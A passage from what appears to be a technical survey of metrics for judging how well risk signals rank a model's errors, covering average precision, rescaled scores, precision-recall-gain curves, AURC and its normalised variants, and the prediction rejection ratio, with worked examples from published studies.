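The floor, the lowest AP a ranking can have, is 0.005 at a base rate of 1%, 0.107 at 20% and 0.307 at 50%. If an evaluator discards correct outputs until half of the test set consists of errors, as some do to balance the classes, the floor can rise by 0.3 without any change in the signal. For a short list, the floor is the mean of i/(N − R + i) over the errors, with i running from 1 to R. In the running example, this is (1/9 + 2/10)/2 = 0.156.

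### Samples with too many risky outputs

Labelling outputs is expensive, and when errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them. Researchers therefore often oversample outputs with high risk scores. This raises the base rate of errors in the sample and can also make the errors easier to rank, so the AP on such a sample shouldn't be taken as the AP on the full set of outputs.

In the Pali study, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Máté Metzger had the panel of language models label 3,000 of 46,479 translations. The sample contained the 500 riskiest translations by a preliminary score and 500 from each of five lower bands, which held about 9,000 each. Each sampled translation from a lower band therefore represents about 18 translations in that band, while each of the top 500 represents only itself.

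The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample. After weighting each band by its true size, Metzger estimated that 2.9% of the full corpus had major errors. The weights also change how well a signal seems to work. One of the tested scores combines how unusual the Pali passage is with how far the translation departs from those of other models. These are its results when reviewers check the riskiest 20%:

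| | In the sample | Weighted to the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs with major errors | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Major errors caught | 71.0% | 60.6% |
| Precision | 24.5% | 8.9% |

Precision falls by a factor of about 2.8. The lower base rate alone accounts for a factor of nearly 2.4, and the rest comes from the choice of sample. Metzger had filled its top band using a preliminary score built partly from the same two ingredients, so the sample had many errors that the tested score was bound to rank highly. Correcting the precision formula for the base rate would not have accounted for this part, because the formula holds only if the errors and correct outputs in the sample resemble those in the corpus.

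The effect on AP would be similar. The 500 riskiest translations contain 140 of the sample's 207 major errors, or 68%, but only about 10% of the estimated 1,363 in the corpus. An unweighted AP would mostly measure how well a signal orders these 500. A weighted AP counts each output once for every output it represents in the corpus, both when computing the precision at an error and when averaging over errors. But the weighted AP is noisy. The nine major errors sampled from the lowest band represent about 167 in the corpus, so moving one of them in the ranking can change the result considerably.

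The strongest signal in the study came from asking capable language models to score each translation from 0 to 100. Its precision was 56.3% in the riskiest 10% of the sample. Ten percent of the corpus is about 4,650 translations, more than three times the estimated number of major errors, so even a perfect ranking could not exceed a precision of about 29% there. Metzger warns against treating comparisons within the sample as corpus estimates.

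### Ways to rescale AP

Researchers have tried several ways to make AP comparable between test sets with different base rates. The simplest are the ratio AP/r and the difference AP − r. Another is the rescaled score

(AP − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is the expected AP of a random ranking. It is 0 for a signal no better than random, 1 for the oracle and negative for anything worse than random. On a single test set, all three put signals in the same order as AP does. Between test sets, they can disagree. The error-detection results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show this clearly, and because each of their three test sets has 10,000 images, the chance level is almost exactly the base rate:

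| Test set | Base rate | AP | Ratio | Difference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.017 | 0.48 | 28.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.43 | 8.7 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.207 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

By the ratio, the signal works far better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. By the rescaled score, it works better on CIFAR-100.

The two disagree because both still depend on the base rate, but in opposite directions. We can see this by applying the same operations to the precision of the earlier signal, which flags 60% of errors and 10% of correct outputs at a single cut-off. As the base rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 3.0 to 5.5, the difference falls from 0.40 to 0.09, and the rescaled value falls from 0.50 to 0.09. So the ratio is higher on test sets where errors are rare, while the difference and the rescaled score are higher where errors are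 common. The rescaled score still shows how far a signal has moved from chance towards perfection on one test set, but it is poor evidence that a signal works better on one test set than on another.

Boyd and colleagues considered rescaling by the random baseline but rejected it because the lowest possible score would still depend on the base rate, and because a negative area seems counter-intuitive. They proposed rescaling by the minimum area instead, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. This helps when researchers average scores over tasks with very different base rates, because no task then adds a large guaranteed minimum to the average. For a risk signal, the useful reference point is chance, but under their version the score of a random ranking varies with the base rate. For a long list, it is about 0.28 at a base rate of 50%, 0.10 at 20% and 0.01 at 2%. Negative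 scores are also useful under the random baseline, because they show that a signal ranks errors worse than a shuffle would.

#### Fixing a reference base rate

Siblini and colleagues instead compute the precision the signal would have at a chosen base rate r₀. They multiply the number of false alarms by r(1 − r₀)/(r₀(1 − r)) and leave the number of errors found unchanged. With r₀ = 0.1, the example signal has 120 errors and 180 reweighted false alarms at a base rate of 0.2, and 12 errors and 18 reweighted false alarms at 0.02, so its precision is 0.40 in both cases. *CoCoScore* likewise adjusts its precision-recall areas to 10% positives.

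In a simulation, Siblini and colleagues lowered the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% while keeping the scores of each class the same. The adjusted area hardly changed, but the ordinary area changed a great deal. On credit card transactions with 0.17% fraud, the formula gave nearly the same values as repeatedly discarding random negatives until the set reached the reference rate.

However, on four datasets with under 1% positives, adjusting the precision-recall area to a reference rate of 50% produced a model ranking closer to AUROC's than to the unadjusted area's. False alarms reduce precision much less at such a high reference rate, which defeats the purpose of using a precision-based measure. Siblini and colleagues therefore advise choosing a reference rate close to the actual one. For error review, the natural choice is the rate reviewers expect in practice. The adjustment can't correct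 for a sample like the Pali one, whose errors are unusually easy to find.

#### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, change the axes of the curve. They argue that averaging precision values in the ordinary way makes little sense, because the F1 score, the standard combination of precision and recall, uses a harmonic mean. They replace precision with precision gain:

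precision gain = (precision − r) / ((1 − r) × precision)

Precision gain is 0 when precision equals the base rate and 1 when precision is perfect. In between, it falls linearly as the number of false alarms per error found rises. Recall gain has the same formula with recall in place of precision. The area under the precision-recall-gain curve is 0 for a signal whose precision always equals the base rate. Flach and Kull proved that this area is related to an expected F1 score on the gain scale.

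Williams showed that precision gain equals 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The example signal therefore has a precision gain of 0.83 at base rates of both 0.2 and 0.02. Recall gain does depend on the base rate, so the area still changes with it. With 60% of errors found, recall gain is 0.83 at a base rate of 0.2 and 0.99 at 0.02.

A bigger problem for error review is that the curve leaves out the top of the list, where recall is below the base rate. If 100 of 500 outputs are errors, it omits the first 19 errors a reviewer finds, which may be all that a small budget allows. Flach and Kull give an example in which this omission reverses the ranking of two models. AdaBoost has a smaller area than logistic regression under the ordinary curve (0.724 against 0.773) but a larger area under the new one (0.714 against 0.687), because the new curve leaves out AdaBoost's poor start.

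When errors are very rare, the curve has the opposite fault. Siblini and colleagues found it hardly usable for a fraud detector with 0.3% positives, because the gains cluster close to 1. At that base rate, half of the recall-gain axis covers recall between 0.3% and 0.6%, and the last 3% covers everything from 10% recall upwards. The area therefore depends almost entirely on the first few positives in the ranking.

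Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks, and in 24% of the tasks the best model by the ordinary area was not the best by the new one. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models, reimplements the new area because the original code had known faults and had not been maintained for years.

AP with its exact chance level is enough to compare signals on one test set. Across test sets, AUROC or AP at a common reference rate is safer than the ratio or the rescaled score, provided the test sets have similar kinds of errors and correct outputs. Publishing N and R with every AP lets readers compute whichever version they prefer.

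### A results table with and without its base rate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration*, study a ranking problem in software testing. When an automated test of a database fails, the failure may be flaky, meaning that it disappears when the test runs again, or it may point to a lasting fault. Their system scores each failure by how likely it is to be flaky, so flaky failures are the positives. They report the area under the precision-recall curve on a simulated dataset and on failures from a real database, TiDB:

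| Method | Simulated data | TiDB |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the database's state before the failure | 0.199 | 0.623 |
| The same measurements plus test metadata | 0.206 | 0.613 |
| Test metadata only | 0.123 | – |
| Test history and recent code changes | 0.124 | – |
| Error messages only (three methods) | – | 0.560 to 0.561 |

The base rate of flaky failures was 56.9% in the real database (194 of 341 labelled TiDB failures) and 12.6% in the simulation (462 of 3,680). This difference may explain why the methods appear to work three times as well on the real database.

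All three methods that use error messages score slightly below the base rate on TiDB, so they order the failures no better than a random ranking. In the simulation, the same is true of test metadata and test history when each is used alone. Zhu and colleagues correctly report that their measurements beat these alternatives, but the alternatives are weak baselines. On TiDB, the measurements score 0.054 above the base rate.

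The ratio and the rescaled score also rank the simulation and TiDB in opposite orders for the method that uses only measurements of the database's state. Its ratio to the base rate is 1.59 in the simulation and 1.10 on TiDB. Its rescaled score, with the base rate as the chance level, is 0.084 in the simulation and 0.125 on TiDB.

Accounting for the size of the test sets may reverse the order of the two datasets once more. The simulated test used the latest fifth of the runs, which contains about 736 failures if they were spread evenly. The chance level is then roughly 0.133 and the rescaled score is 0.076. The TiDB figure is a mean from repeated five-fold cross-validation, in which each fold holds about 68 failures. If the area is AP and the mean is over separate folds, a random ranking would average about 0.593, and the rescaled score on TiDB falls to 0.073. If the scores come from all 341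 failures ranked together, chance is 0.576 and the rescaled score is 0.111. With folds this small, which dataset appears to score higher can depend on how the evaluators averaged.

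## The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, against coverage, the fraction of outputs accepted. It starts with the lowest-risk output and adds the others one at a time in order of rising risk. The area under the curve (AURC) is the curve's average height, so lower is better.

In the running example, ranking A's two errors are first and eighth from the risky end, and ranking B's are third and fourth. Outputs are accepted starting from the safe end, so A's errors are the third and tenth outputs accepted, and B's are the seventh and eighth.

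| Outputs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mean | | 0.153 | 0.082 |

A's curve jumps to one third when the first error comes in, then sinks as correct outputs dilute that error, and rises again at the last step. Both curves end at the base rate of 0.2, because the order no longer matters once every output is in. The last row is the AURC:

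AURC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the k safest outputs) / k

where k runs from 1 to N. AURC prefers B, as AUROC does, while average precision prefers A.

The formula weights every coverage equally, whether or not anyone would use it. A hospital that plans to accept eight or nine verdicts in ten would do better with A, whose selective risk at those coverages is half of B's. B has the better AURC because its selective risk is zero at coverages from 0.3 to 0.6.

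### How much each error counts

AURC can also be written as a sum over the errors alone, which makes it easier to see what drives the score. Let i be an output's place counting from the least confident, so that i = 1 is the riskiest. An error at place i joins the accepted outputs when k reaches N − i + 1, and it stays among them from then on. At each of those steps it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its total contribution is

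1/(N − i + 1) + … + 1/N = H_N − H_(N−i)

where H_N is again the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and H_0 is 0. AURC is the sum of these weights over all errors, divided by N. For ten outputs the weights are:

| Place, from the least confident | Weight of an error there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 2.93 |

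An error in the most confident output counts 29 times as much as one in the least confident. Ranking A's errors have weights of 0.10 and 1.43, which add up to 1.53 and give an AURC of 0.153. The error at place 8 contributes nearly all of that. Ranking B's errors have weights of 0.34 and 0.48.

The ten weights average exactly one, as do the weights for a list of any length. At step k, each of the k accepted outputs receives 1/k, so each step adds 1 to the total weight. After N steps the total is N, which averages to one across the N outputs. AURC is therefore the ordinary error rate with the errors reweighted according to how confident the model was.

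Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weights for a whole population of outputs, of which a test set is only a sample. They define AURC there as an average over thresholds: pick an output at random, use its confidence as the threshold, and take the error rate among all outputs that are at least as confident. Reversing the order of the two averages collects everything that a single output contributes. Let G be its confidence percentile, the share of outputs that are no more confident than it is. The output passes every threshold at a percentile t below G, and at each of those the accepted share is 1 − t. Its weight is therefore the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to G, which is

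weight = −ln(1 − G)

The weight is 0.69 for an error at the median confidence, 2.30 at the 90th percentile and 4.61 at the 99th. It passes the average of one at about the 63rd percentile. The most confident tenth of outputs accounts for 33% of the total weight, and the less confident half for only 15%. The weight has no upper limit. In a sample of N outputs, the most confident output has a weight of H_N, which is 5.19 for 100 outputs and 7.49 for 1,000.

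### Confident errors

Luo and colleagues consider it sensible that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives more weight to errors among the most confident outputs. Raising the confidence threshold removes the least confident outputs first, so the most confident ones stay in nearly every accepted set. An error among them therefore does harm at almost any threshold users might choose.

*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) objects that the weights on the most confident outputs are extremely large, even though the order of those outputs usually means little. It proposes a training objective that uses only outputs below a confidence threshold.

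Reordering the correct outputs among themselves doesn't change AURC, so the objection matters only when an error ranks near the top, but there it matters a great deal. Among 1,000 outputs, moving an error from the most confident place to the tenth reduces its weight from 7.49 to 4.66, and the confidence scores of those ten outputs may differ only in the fourth decimal place.

A single confident error can dominate AURC when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are errors. A signal that ranks those ten as the riskiest has an AURC of about 0.00006. If one of the ten is instead ranked as the most confident output, AURC rises to 0.0075, three quarters of the 0.01 that a random ranking would average. The same change lowers AUROC and average precision only from 1 to about 0.90. A confident answer that disagrees with the reference label may also mean that the label is wrong, so the few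 most confident errors are worth reading before trusting a comparison of AURC values.

The left end of the curve is also estimated from the fewest outputs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on models that can decline to answer scientific questions, bounds the sampling error of selective risk. For a fixed threshold with n accepted outputs, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). By this bound, guaranteeing an error rate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% probability takes 185 accepted outputs. On a test set of 1,000, every point below 18.5% coverage has too few. The bound is cautious when errors are rare, but estimates from fewer outputs are still less certain. The paper recommends judging signals at moderate coverage, whereas AURC includes the whole range.

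### AURC in small samples

A test set gives only an estimate of the population's AURC, and one source of error is that an output's place in the sample doesn't reveal its exact percentile. Zhou and colleagues worked out how far the sample weights are off on average. For an output at percentile G in a sample of N, their formula for the bias simplifies to

bias = 1/N − (G^N/N + G^(N+1)/(N+1) + …)

The bias is positive for less confident outputs, where the powers of G are close to zero, and negative for highly confident ones. At the 99th percentile, the sample weight is too low by an average of 1.76 with 10 outputs and 0.21 with 100. With 1,000 outputs, it is within about 0.001 of the true value.

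Much of this cancels in AURC. The expected value of each weight is at most 1/N too high, so the expected AURC is at most r/N above the population value. With 100 outputs and a base rate of 0.2, that limit is 0.002. If the error rate falls steadily as confidence rises, as it should with a useful signal, the expected AURC isn't too low either. On average, a small test set therefore makes a good signal look very slightly worse than it is.

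Random variation is the larger problem. Zhou and colleagues also derived the mean squared error of each weight, which averages H_N/N over a sample, or 0.29 for 10 outputs and 0.0075 for 1,000. But for the most confident output, the mean squared error approaches 1.64 rather than zero as the sample grows, so its weight is typically off by about 1.3 even in a very large test set.

To show that AURC nevertheless converges, they split its error into two parts. One comes from using sample weights in place of the true ones, and the other is the sampling error that would remain if the true weights were known. They prove that the first part shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / N). The second shrinks faster than this bound, in proportion to 1/√N, so the total error also shrinks at least as fast as the bound. Going from 100 to 10,000 outputs reduces this upper bound by a factor of about 7, compared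 with 10 for the error of an ordinary average.

Zhou and colleagues checked the theory by splitting test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 items and comparing each batch's AURC with the full test set's. The average gap shrank steadily as the batches grew. It did not shrink reliably for SELE, a simpler score that Franc and colleagues proposed in 2023 as an approximation that is easier to optimise. SELE replaces the weight H_N − H_(N−i) with i/N, which never exceeds 1, so SELE stays well below the true AURC however large the sample.

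Franc and colleagues also claimed that twice the SELE score is always at least as high as AURC. Zhou and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample of five outputs in which only the most confident one is wrong. That error has a weight of 2.28 in AURC but 2 in the doubled SELE score.

#### Training on AURC

Small samples matter partly because developers have begun to train models on AURC, and training handles only a few outputs at a time. The weighted form suits training because sorting a batch once gives every output its weight. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers in batches of 128, with a smooth loss in place of the 0-or-1 error. One network, ResNet18, reached an AURC of 0.0447 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.0497 after fine-tuning with the usual loss. Fine-tuning with SELE worked equally well there, so a poor estimate of AURC can still be a good training target.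 A lower AURC after training doesn't prove that the ranking improved, because the network may have made fewer errors.

Luo and colleagues adapted the weights to language models that state a confidence with each answer. Plain AURC is a weak reward because it penalises errors but gives nothing for a correct answer, however confident the model was. They add the weight to the reward if the answer is right and subtract it if the answer is wrong. In a batch of ten, the most confident answer gains or loses 2.93 and the least confident one 0.10. Because the weights average one, the total penalty divided by N is 2 × AURC − 1, so the same outcome minimises both. To get a meaningful ranking from small batches, they pool several attempts at several questions and rank them together.

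### The chance level

A random ranking has an expected AURC of exactly r, the base rate, because its expected selective risk is r at every coverage and AURC is the mean of these risks. The weights lead to the same result, since a random ranking gives each error an average weight of one. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this baseline, which it represents as a flat line at the overall error rate.

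This holds for a list of any length, whereas a random ranking's expected average precision is noticeably above the base rate on short lists.

The exact result requires weights that average one. Zhou and colleagues also study a variant with weights −ln(1 − i/(N + 1)), which has the same limit in large samples. For ten outputs, these weights average only 0.887, so a random ranking with a base rate of 0.2 would score 0.177. Comparing that variant with the base rate would therefore make every signal look slightly better than it is.

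In the running example, chance is 0.2 and both rankings beat it, but with only two errors that is weak evidence. Of the 45 possible orders, 19 score at least as well as A and 7 at least as well as B. A random order is more likely than not to beat chance, since 25 of the 45 score below 0.2. This happens because the weights are lopsided, so a few orders with an error at the confident end score very badly and raise the average. With a single error in a long list, about 63% of random orders beat the average.

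Since the chance-level AURC equals the error rate, a model that makes few errors has a low AURC even if its risk signal is useless. On a test set with 5% errors, random scores have an average AURC of 0.05, which is better than ranking B's 0.082. AURC values from models or test sets with different error rates are therefore poor evidence of which signal ranks better, unless they are rescaled first.

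### Accuracy-rejection curves

Many papers plot the same information as an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the accuracy of the remaining answers after rejecting a growing share of the most uncertain ones. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the area under this curve is exactly one minus AURC if both areas average over the same cut-offs. That gives 0.847 for ranking A and 0.918 for ranking B. A higher area is better, and the chance baseline is the model's accuracy on all its answers. *CUSP* (2026), which studies teams of models that reason together, stops its curve just short of rejecting every answer, so its area is slightly below one minus AURC.

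*Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) used these curves for classifiers that diagnose disease from gene activity. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) applied the area under the curve to language models and called it AUARC. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presented the same area as a new measure called AURAC, and both names are still in use.

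Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect made-up answers that change from one attempt to the next. To compute their signal, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. They chose AURAC to show how much accuracy users would gain if the system declined the most uncertain questions, and they noted that AURAC depends more on the model's overall accuracy than AUROC does.

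One of their tests used 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AURAC than P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true. But when each signal was used to reject the riskiest 20% of claims, the claims that remained were slightly more accurate under P(True). A team that planned to reject 20% of the claims would therefore have had no reason to choose semantic entropy for its higher AURAC.

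Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, used AURAC for language models that answer questions about sound recordings. They print each model's plain accuracy beside it, which gives readers the chance level. Some of their results for P(True) show why that column is necessary:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURAC | AURAC minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-Bench (includes unanswerable questions) | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
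| MMAU (general audio questions) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Audio-Hallucination | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Audio-Hallucination | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The signal with the best AUROC has by far the lowest AURAC, because its model gets only 18% of the questions right. The highest AURAC, 0.95, is 0.06 above what random rejection would give. Subtracting the model's accuracy helps but doesn't make the rows fully comparable, since a model that is already 89% accurate can gain at most 0.11.

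The last row has an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance, and an AURAC of 0.83, which is better than the model's accuracy of 0.80. A single ranking can produce both. If the two errors in the running example were at places 5 and 7, accuracy would be 0.80, AUROC 0.44 and AURAC 0.83. The AURAC is below the 0.97 of the best possible order because some correct outputs rank as riskier than the errors. It stays above 0.80 because the three safest outputs are all correct, so the curve starts at full accuracy. Tied scores or a different choice of cut-offs could also have produced the published figures.

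*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. It classes AURC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve as ranking metrics, along with AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Of the 146 papers that test whether a signal predicts correctness, 81 report only ranking metrics. The term "ranking metric" fits AUROC better than AURC, which also improves when the model is right more often.

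That extra reward doesn't distort the comparison if every signal scores the same answers. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), which studies models that take in text, sound and images, compares signals this way. The model answers each question several times, the majority answer becomes its final answer, and every signal ranks those same final answers. Accuracy is identical for all the signals, so any difference in AURAC comes from the ranking.

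## Separating ranking quality from the error rate

An accurate model can have a low AURC even if its risk signal is useless, so some researchers rescale AURC to measure only how well the signal ranks errors. Others deliberately keep the error rate in the score, because an undetected error does the same harm whether it results from an inaccurate model or a poor risk signal.

### Excess AURC

No ranking can bring AURC down to zero if the model makes errors, because every error comes in by the time coverage reaches 1. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtracted this unavoidable part. The oracle accepts all the correct outputs first, so its selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − r. If it then accepts a further share x of the outputs, all of them errors, its selective risk is x/(1 − r + x). Integrating from x = 0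 to x = r gives

oracle AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

The exact value for a list of N outputs with R errors is the sum of i/(N − R + i) for i from 1 to R, divided by N. In the running example, this is (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.031. The approximation gives 0.021, so it is too inaccurate for short lists. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 from the sum and 0.04800 from the approximation.

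Excess AURC, or E-AURC, is the AURC minus the oracle's AURC. It is 0.122 for ranking A, 0.050 for ranking B and 0 for the oracle.

Geifman and colleagues presented E-AURC as a way to make meaningful comparisons across problems, but it still depends heavily on the error rate. A random ranking's AURC is r, so its E-AURC is r minus the oracle's AURC, which is

−(1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

Subtracting the oracle's AURC lowers the chance level from 0.05 to 0.049 at an error rate of 5%, and from 0.30 to 0.25 at 30%. The change is small when errors are rare because the oracle's AURC is then only about r²/2, where r is the error rate.

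Researchers still use E-AURC. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports it for language-model hallucinations and describes it as a unitless measure between 0 and 1. A random ranking never exceeds 0.37 at any error rate, and even the worst possible ranking stays below 0.70, so the stated range could make a score of 0.3 look better than it is.

### Normalised AURC

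Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divided E-AURC by the value it takes for a random ranking:

normalised AURC = (AURC − oracle AURC) / (r − oracle AURC)

The oracle scores 0 and a random ranking scores 1 on average. In the running example the denominator is 0.200 − 0.031 = 0.169, so A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.30. A signal worse than random scores above 1, and in this example the score would reach 2.69 if the two errors were the most confident outputs.

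The division can reverse a comparison. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, published the accuracy, AURC and E-AURC of several image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| Classifier | Error rate | AURC | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random ranking | Normalised AURC |
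|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 28.2% | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.238 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | 24.4% | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.212 | 0.36 |
| ViT | 16.7% | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.153 | 0.17 |
| SwinTran | 15.6% | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.143 | 0.29 |

SwinTran has a lower E-AURC than DenseNet121, but only because it makes fewer errors. Relative to chance, DenseNet121's confidence scores rank its errors better.

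Ao and colleagues also criticised E-AURC, but for including low coverages that nobody would use. Their alternative counts only the excess area at coverages above 1 − r. It depends even more on the error rate, because its chance level shrinks roughly with the square of the error rate. The chance level is 0.035 for DenseNet121 and 0.011 for SwinTran. The published scores are 0.015 for DenseNet121, which is 43% of chance, and 0.007 for SwinTran, which is 57% of chance. DenseNet121 therefore does better relative to chance, even though SwinTran's raw score is much lower.

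Galil and colleagues had recommended AUROC for the same reason, but Cattelan and Silva decided against it, arguing that tuning a signal by AUROC may worsen its AURC. Normalised AURC avoids this conflict because, for a given model, it always rises and falls with AURC.

They applied normalised AURC to 84 ImageNet classifiers. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the usual confidence score had a normalised AURC of 0.44, and no threshold brought the error rate among accepted images below 5%. Rescaling the network's raw outputs and using the largest as the confidence score reduced the normalised AURC to 0.17. The classifier could then accept 55% of the images with an error rate of 2% among them. Changes of this kind improved the confidence scores of 58 of the 84 classifiers. Afterwards, accuracy almost entirely determined the classifiers' order by plain AURC. This means that when signals are about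 equally good, plain AURC mostly ranks classifiers by accuracy.

#### What remains of the error rate

Normalised AURC does not remove the error rate completely. Take the earlier signal that flags 60% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, and assume a long list with a random order within the flagged and the unflagged outputs:

| Error rate | E-AURC | Normalised AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
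| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The signal separates errors from correct outputs equally well in every row, but E-AURC grows about twentyfold and normalised AURC changes by 0.08. Cattelan and Silva found that more accurate classifiers tended to have a lower normalised AURC, and concluded that better models are better at predicting their own failures. The change in normalised AURC seen here could account for a small part of that trend.

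The normalisation is most useful when error rates are extreme. *When should we trust the annotation?* studies a system that identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking candidates from a database. The system's first choice is right for only 13.1% of spectra, but the right molecule is in its top 20 for 47.6%. One of the tested signals is the combined uncertainty of five separately trained networks about which candidate is correct. Its normalised AURC, which the paper calls relative AURC, is 0.347 when only the first choice counts and 0.359 when the top 20 count. Its plain AURC is about 0.69 and 0.30 respectively, which would make the same signal seem far better at the easier task. But even a perfect signal would have a plain AURC of about 0.60 when only the first choice counts. Another signal, uncertainty about the molecule's individual structural features, had a relative AURC of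 0.917, hardly better than random.

The direction of the scale varies between papers. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026), a study of classifying sentences in several languages as simple or complex, also rescales the area between a random and an oracle ranking, but it lists higher values as better. A normalised score of 0.2 could be good or bad, depending on the paper.

### The prediction rejection ratio

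The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also scores a signal on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. The two versions in use can give quite different values for the same ranking.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) describes the original PRR, which Malinin had introduced in earlier work. It assumes that a person corrects every rejected output. The curve plots the combined error rate of the model and person against the share of outputs rejected. With a random ranking, the curve falls in a straight line from r to 0, because rejecting half of the outputs removes half of the errors on average. The oracle's curve reaches 0 once the person has checked a share r of the outputs. The PRR is the area between the random line and the signal's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the oracle's curve.

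When every output is either right or wrong, this ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Each error stays in the system until the person has worked through all the outputs ranked above it, so the area under the curve depends on how many there are. Some of these are other errors, and their total across all errors is the same for every ranking. The rest are correct outputs, and each one forms a misordered pair with the error. The area therefore depends only on the number of misordered pairs, as AUROC does. In the running example, the PRR is 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B.

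The other version ignores rejected outputs and averages the quality of the rest. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses this version over all rejection rates. For right-or-wrong outputs, the result is 1 minus the normalised AURC, apart from small differences in how programs calculate the area. That gives 0.28 for A and 0.70 for B. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) also scores the remaining outputs, but only for rejection rates up to 50%.

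Papers that use either version tend to cite the same source, so a reader has to check what happens to rejected outputs. One clue is whether the random curve falls or stays flat. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that it falls in the original version because someone answers the rejected queries correctly. It stays flat in the accuracy-rejection version, which leaves those queries out.

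Unlike AUROC, both versions accept graded quality scores. Malinin and Gales scored speech transcripts by their share of wrong words and translations by their similarity to a reference. On recordings of read books, most transcripts were nearly perfect and a few were very bad, so the oracle could remove much of the error by rejecting a few transcripts. Translation quality varied more evenly, so the oracle did little better than random rejection. The PRR measures how much of the possible gain a signal achieves, but a high PRR has little practical value when the possible gain is small.

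### Judging the model and the signal together

Removing the error rate from the measure is a mistake if the signal itself affects that rate. Some signals require retraining the model with a different objective or averaging many randomised runs, and either can change which outputs are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues warned that a method that makes the model less accurate may add errors that are easy to detect, which may raise the method's AUROC.

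In ranking B, for example, the two errors are at places 3 and 4, below two correct outputs. If retraining the model made those two outputs wrong as well and changed nothing else, the errors would fill places 1 to 4, a perfect ranking. AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 1 and normalised AURC would improve from 0.30 to 0, even though the model would make twice as many errors. AURC would correctly worsen, from 0.082 to 0.113.

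Reporting accuracy next to AUROC would reveal the problem but wouldn't show which system is better overall. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as a single score for both accuracy and ranking quality. They considered its weighting of the two meaningful and saw no need for researchers to choose their own weights.

### The case against AURC

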